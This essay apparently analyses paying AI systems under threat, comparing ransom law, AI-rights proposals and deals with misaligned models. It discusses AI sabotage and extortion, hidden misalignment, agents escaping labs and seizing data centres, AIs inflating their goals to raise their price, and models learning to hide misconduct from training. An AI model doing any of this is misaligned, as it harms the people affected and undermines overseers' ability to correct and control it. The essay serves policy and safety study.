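In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law is pushing people and AIs towards conflict. They point out that an AI's owner can take anything it earns, break any promise to it or threaten to delete it. They would give capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. An AI could then offer to develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and both sides would gain.

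Their argument rests on a simple game. Humans and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone, with these invented payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to destroy or disable it has nothing more to fear from a penalty (Salib and Goldstein 2026). A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

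However, courts can enforce small bargains. If each side gains 3 from every trade, then after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack. Both sides then do better by trading than by attacking, as long as they expect to go on trading. The wage in *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly replaces one huge promise not to rebel with a series of small daily payments.

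This depends on both sides expecting to trade for a long time. Suppose that before each trade, there is a one in a thousand chance that dealings will end. Each side can then expect about 1,000 more trades, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than the 5,000 it would gain from a surprise attack. An early AI that expects a newer model to replace it within months might reason the same way. The right to sue anyone who destroys it would help by making its future more secure. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an AI so powerful that it has little to fear from a war and little to gain from trade.

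They also reject a weaker alternative, protecting AIs only from deletion and similar harms. In their model, an AI would accept this only if it got more than 1,000 from obeying, and humans would keep to it only if they got more than 3,000 from the AI's work. Both can get enough if the total to be shared is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999, in which case the two sides go back to fighting. Trade avoids this problem because it increases the total.

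These rights would affect the three cases differently. The hospital would still be paying a ransom, though it could sue the AI and ask a court to seize its wallet. The sabotage case would become much clearer, because a model that disliked its work could resign or ask for better pay, and one that took the pay and spoiled the work would breach its contract.

The disclosure case might change in the opposite direction, because Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, perhaps including a duty to cooperate with monitoring and to disclose certain information to regulators. An AI with a duty to reveal its misalignment could no longer properly sell that information, so money paid for it would look more like a ransom.

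Salib and Goldstein also write that if humans could destroy an AI at will, human offers "would resemble threats much more than bargains". In the disclosure case, the developer offers the model money, but the model may expect to be retrained if it refuses. This is a real offer if the baseline is what the law permits, because the developer is entitled to retrain its own software, but it could be a threat if the baseline is what the model is owed morally, as in Nozick's example of the slave. What the model is owed depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, which nobody has settled.

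Giving AIs legal rights in order to keep the peace could be a kind of ransom. Matthew Barnett, who favours letting AIs own themselves and make contracts, concedes in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that granting rights in response to signs of misalignment seems risky and would be very unpopular. If Parliament gave AIs rights because one had locked a hospital's records, it would be giving in to extortion. Salib and Goldstein propose granting the rights early, before any AI is strong enough to make such a threat. That wouldn't be a ransom, because nobody would have demanded it, but legislators would have to act before they could see the danger.

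*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should own its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and the computing resources it needs to exist. Under that rule, a model that asked for enough chips to keep running would be claiming its own property. The model in the sabotage case demands chips to use as it likes, which is still more than it would own.

### Can an entity without rights bargain at all?

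Sceptics could argue that an AI today has no claims to drop and no legally protected freedoms, so it has nothing lawful to give up and every deal with it is a ransom. Stephen Fowler took a similar view in the comments on Nardo's proposal. He wrote that something has gone seriously wrong if safety depends on "bribing an AI", and another commenter replied that something had already gone seriously wrong.

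The objection is right about settlements in the strict sense, since an AI can't bring a lawsuit and so can't settle one. But most lawful payments aren't settlements. Someone who buys a loaf of bread isn't paying the baker to give up a legal claim. Payments to a creature without rights can also differ in kind. A dog has no legal rights, yet giving it a biscuit for fetching the newspaper is plainly different from giving it one for returning a shoe it stole.

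The phrase "no right" also has more than one meaning, as the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld showed in 1913. A burglar has no right to enter a house because the law imposes a duty on him to stay out. A fox has no right to enter either, but only because the law gives foxes no duties or permissions at all. AI systems are in the fox's position, and their lack of rights doesn't mean that everything they do, or decline to do, is a wrong that people must pay them to stop.

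It is therefore more useful to ask what the payer was already entitled to. The hospital has a right to its records against everyone, so paying to get them back is paying a ransom, whether a person or an AI holds them. The developer has a right not to be deceived about its research, so paying to end the deception is also paying a ransom. But it has no right to a discovery that the model hasn't made or, in the disclosure case, to a confession. Owning the model doesn't give the developer a legal claim to the model's best efforts. An AI without rights can still sell what the buyer was not already owed, even if it has to rely on a foundation or on someone's word for payment.

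This approach is hard to apply when a model openly refuses a task and asks for computing power to change its mind. The model deceives nobody, and the developer can't point to anything it is owed. But calling that a bargain assumes that the model is allowed to refuse, which no law has established. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that legislators could make AI systems "addressable and accountable" without giving them rights like those of humans. An AI might then owe damages for deceiving someone, but legislators would still have to decide separately whether it could turn down work.

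A developer could resist a model's threats even if the model had generous rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) argues that a secure legal status might encourage advanced AIs to cooperate, but notes that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. A developer facing the sabotage demand could then lawfully switch the model off while others checked its research, and would have less reason to pay.

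## What rule on paying under threat should AI developers and legislators adopt?

A developer that wants to make deals with its AI models needs them to believe that it will pay for cooperation but will pay nothing to end a threat. It is hard to convince them of both, because a company that pays generously for good behaviour may look like one that would also pay to avoid trouble. Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers don't have this problem, since they don't want to do regular business with them.

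### Paying more to the more dangerous

*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (Finnveden, 2025) suggests that AI companies make their models a standing promise: if a model helps the company without first agreeing on compensation, the company will try to compensate it enough that it doesn't regret helping. A model could then report a security hole immediately instead of negotiating first.

Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, sees a flaw in this idea. The payment depends on what the model gave up by helping, so a model that planned to steal earns far more for the same service than one that didn't. Suppose two models each report a similar security hole. One would never have exploited it, so a token payment is enough. The other was planning to use it to steal $1 million, with a 10% chance of success, so it has given up an expected $100,000 and the company owes it at least that. At worst,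 Finnveden says, AIs might make their own goals more aggressive to raise their price.

He thinks people with better technology could probably detect such changes and refuse to reward them, but that only helps with payments that can wait. A simpler remedy is to offer a fixed price, such as $20,000 for any serious security hole, so that a model gains nothing by being ruthless. A would-be thief would then keep quiet, and its information is what the company most needs. The fixed price still seems better, even though the company may lose some reports, because a price that rises with the danger gives later models a reason to be dangerous.

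Finnveden also considers paying AIs a share of the value they add, but finds it unclear what baseline to measure that value from. If a model has been sabotaging research, stopping is worth a lot to the developer compared with continued sabotage, but nothing compared with honest work. A rule against ransoms therefore has to use honest work as the baseline.

### Does offering deals invite blackmail?

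Stephen Fowler, who objected to "bribing an AI" in the comments on Nardo's proposal, also feared that research on AI deals "increases the likelihood of credible blackmail threats". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a technical reason for this concern. Tools that let AI agents make binding commitments may also let them make convincing threats. Ransomware, for example, would be more effective if attackers could guarantee to restore the files after payment. A reliable guarantee would remove a good reason not to pay the JADEPUFFER agent, which threw away its key.

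Another commenter replied that an AI may try sabotage or escape if it has no other way to get what it wants, and that a trustworthy standing offer would give it a safer option. This is a good reason to think deals could reduce the danger overall, but they might still make blackmail more common.

The argument became more concrete after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Elias Schmied's Shortform* considers what people should do if a group of AI agents copied itself out of its lab and took over data centres elsewhere. Schmied would ask to speak to a representative and invite the agents to return voluntarily, offering them a guarantee against deletion and perhaps some computing power of their own. Such agents might only want the higher task scores that their developers had trained them to seek.

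One reader objected that such an offer would give agents a reason to escape and frighten people. Schmied replied that the gains from trade usually outweigh this risk, and that the Hugging Face agents had refrained even from some mild manipulation of people. The reader, unpersuaded, asked, "You concede stuff only to scary agents who hold leverage?" AIs would then have a reason to acquire leverage they would not otherwise care about, such as biological weapons. They could also attempt a takeover first and negotiate only if it failed.

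The reader is right about the incentive, and the restraint of one group of agents is weak evidence of how later ones will behave. But the main problem is that Schmied's offer would reward the agents that escaped and give nothing to the copies that stayed. If the developer gave the same computing power to the copies that stayed, agents would gain no advantage by escaping.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by Alex Mallen, recommends something similar. Developers would satisfy an AI's cheap, harmless preferences as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. A model that made a threat would then lose something it already had. This depends on finding out what the model wants. When Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, it generally denied having preferences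 of its own, and if that is true, the developer has nothing to withhold.

### Five tools from ransom law

No legislature appears to have considered using ransom law to regulate payments to an AI. The table shows how five of its tools might be adapted:

| Tool | What it would mean here | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Nobody may give an AI a benefit to end a threat | Legislators | In advance |
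| Prior consent | The payer must ask the government first | A national-security official | Within hours, if it is to be useful |
| Reporting after payment | The payer tells a regulator what it paid and why | The payer | At once, with a report the next day |
| Limits on insurers | Insurers may not reimburse the payment | The insurer, under rules set by law | Weeks or months later |
| Leniency | A payer under extreme pressure breaks the law but may escape punishment | Prosecutors and courts | Months or years later |

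Under a ban, nobody has to decide under pressure whether to pay. Its main weakness is that a ransom can be hard to distinguish from a bargain. Under Redwood's deal, a developer pays the AI partly for useful work and partly to end sabotage, so the developer could call the whole payment a wage, much as Uber called a ransom a bounty. If the developer paid with time on its own chips, inspectors might never notice.

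Requiring consent would give the decision to someone with wider responsibilities than the payer. In the comments on *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a reader argued that technology companies have no authority to negotiate for their government or for humanity, and that governments would take an "extremely grim view" of individuals who tried. The author agreed that companies lack this authority and would be happy for governments to take over if they took the risk seriously. The main problem is speed, because British officials have seven working days to answer a request about terrorist financing, while an AI could set a deadline of ten minutes. The British procedure treats silence as consent, but a rule for AI threats would have to treat it as refusal, or an AI could get its money by moving faster than the officials.

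Reporting a payment afterwards leaves the payer free to act in an emergency and lets officials warn other users of the same model, but it doesn't prevent the payment. Public reports could also do harm, because developers train new models on text from the internet, and training on reports of successful threats may make a model more likely to threaten people. Payers should therefore report to officials in confidence.

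Limits on insurers would matter most in the hospital case, where the payer is an ordinary organisation that may have cyber insurance. They would hardly affect a developer, which can meet its model's demands with computing power it already owns. Companies that rent out computing power would be a better target for regulation than insurers, because an AI that has escaped from its developer needs computers to run on.

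If the law relied on prosecutors to be lenient, a hospital's managers would have to decide whether to pay for the return of their intensive-care systems before they knew whether they would be charged. Prosecutors could publish guidance to reassure them, but an AI could read it and design a threat that met the conditions for leniency. Developers also deserve less leniency than hospitals when the threat comes from their own model, since they built it and had time to prepare.

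### Where the comparison with kidnappers fails

A developer may run thousands of copies of one model. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that a copy might value money paid to another copy as much as its own, or not at all. If the copies don't care about each other's money, paying one won't satisfy the rest, and meeting a $10,000 demand from each of a thousand copies would cost $10 million. Transformer notes that it is also unclear whether a deal with one copy would bind the others.

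Copies of a model could learn through shared files, messages or later training whether its developer paid or refused. A developer that gives in to its own model will probably face the next demand itself, so it has more reason to refuse than the shipowners who paid Somali pirates, who could each leave others to suffer the consequences.

If a model completes a task by threatening someone and earns a high score, training makes it more likely to threaten people, even if no copy of the model ever reasons about ransoms. Developers can leave such episodes out of the training data, an option governments don't have with kidnappers, who remember being paid.

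Punishing a model for the threats developers notice is riskier. Redwood Research discusses a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a company catches some of a model's misconduct and trains against it. The model learns to hide its misconduct better, until the company sees none. The scenario is hypothetical, but it gives developers a reason not to treat an absence of threats as proof that the training worked.

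An AI that gets nothing from its developer may get an offer from someone else, such as a criminal or another AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, warns of a "bidding war" that could drive up the price of cooperation. *Risk-Averse AIs* replies that an AI that is cautious enough would choose the more reliable payer over the more generous one. That depends on the developer having trained the AI to be that cautious.

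**Threats too large to refuse.** Suppose an AI threatens to cause £10 billion of damage unless it is paid £50 million, and officials think there is a 1% chance that it can and will do so. Refusing has an expected cost of £100 million, twice the demand, so refusing makes financial sense only if it saves at least £50 million by discouraging later threats. If the threat is to destroy civilisation, there may be no later threats to discourage, and an AI has little reason to believe that anyone would refuse.

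Preparation can make a refusal to pay more believable, as backups do for ransomware victims. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends protecting food supplies, medicines and electricity from the effects of an emergency shutdown. Officials would then be more willing to order one, and an AI would be less certain that a takeover could succeed.

Jenkins found that kidnapping declines where police catch the kidnappers, but police can't arrest an AI. A developer can shut down a model it controls, but Gruetzemacher warns that even after people contain a hostile AI, dormant copies of it might remain on other devices and start up again when containment is relaxed.

 

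In *Rogue AI is already here*, a commentary for Fortune, Krueger (2026) argues that creating AI systems that could go rogue and kill people is endangerment, and that prosecuting their builders should be an option. The penalty would instead fall on people, who can respond to it. But a developer that feared prosecution would have a reason to hide an AI's demand and pay quietly, and the AI could then demand more for keeping the secret.

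### Never pay, pay with permission, or treat it as something else

Nobody appears to have published a full defence of a rule against ever paying an AI under threat, though Schmied's critic gives the main argument for one. Such a rule might work better on AIs than on kidnappers. Jenkins observed that kidnappers may not have heard of a government's policy, whereas a developer can train its models on documents that explain its policy. But people outside the company could die because of a refusal they had no part in. A developer might also abandon the rule in a real emergency, and its models could predict that.

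An exception that let officials license payments would allow for such emergencies. The argument for it is that someone will pay anyway if enough lives are at stake, and that a well-informed official would choose better than a frightened executive. This argument also seems to have no published defender. One problem is that if the threshold for a license were published, an AI would know how much harm to threaten. Officials could keep the threshold secret, but then payers wouldn't know what the law allowed.

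Several writers propose responses that have little to do with ransom law. Gruetzemacher treats an AI that deliberately escapes human control as a security emergency, and would contain it by cutting off the computers, networks and power it needs, then eliminate the threat before restoring them. Schmied would treat escaped agents gently, like misbehaving children. These approaches suit different AIs, but officials may not know which kind they are facing.

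Carlsmith and Finnveden would focus on giving AIs better reasons to cooperate, and both advise against threatening AIs with punishment. Carlsmith finds such threats morally disturbing and fears a future in which powerful agents harm each other just to make their threats believable. A developer can follow this advice and still refuse to pay, since refusing a demand doesn't require making a threat in return.

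*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tries to make threats less harmful without refusing them all. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives in. Bob tells the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

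The researchers used 101 scenarios to test four ways of getting a model to respond to a harmless substitute threat as it would to the ordinary one. Instructing the model worked much less well than fine-tuning it, or than a three-step method in which the model recognises the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one and answers that in a fresh context. The technique could limit the damage when AI agents bargain for people, but only if the attacker chooses the harmless threat. It would not discourage demands, because the agent is meant to give in as often as before.

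### A rule developers could adopt now

The most promising rule is to fix the rewards before anyone makes a threat. A developer would give every copy of a model the same benefits as long as it behaved, and publish prices for useful information. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's proposal for early schemers suggests paying something for an admission of misalignment and more for compelling evidence. The developer should pay only for confessions that come before any demand. Under this rule, the model in the disclosure case would get its reward, but the model in the sabotage case would get nothing for stopping and would lose its usual benefits while other models rechecked its work.

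The policy should also forbid individual employees from negotiating with a model that makes threats. Participants in the discussion of Nardo's proposal worried that a culture of bargaining with AIs would encourage researchers to make private deals. One supporter of deals with AIs conceded that this made the approach more likely to do harm.

Legislators could continue to allow ordinary deals with AIs but require developers to report any threat from a model immediately. A developer would need official consent to pay, and officials would give it only to prevent deaths. No reply would count as refusal. This rule keeps some of the weaknesses of a licence, but it makes payment slow and uncertain, which should make threats less attractive. Hospitals and other outside victims should follow the same rules as for human attackers, because they often can't tell whether the attacker is a human or an AI.

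All of this depends on whether a stated policy changes what models do. Developers could test that by placing models in simulations where a threat would be profitable, telling only some of them about the policy, and comparing how often each group makes threats. Models that recognise the simulation may behave well regardless, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.
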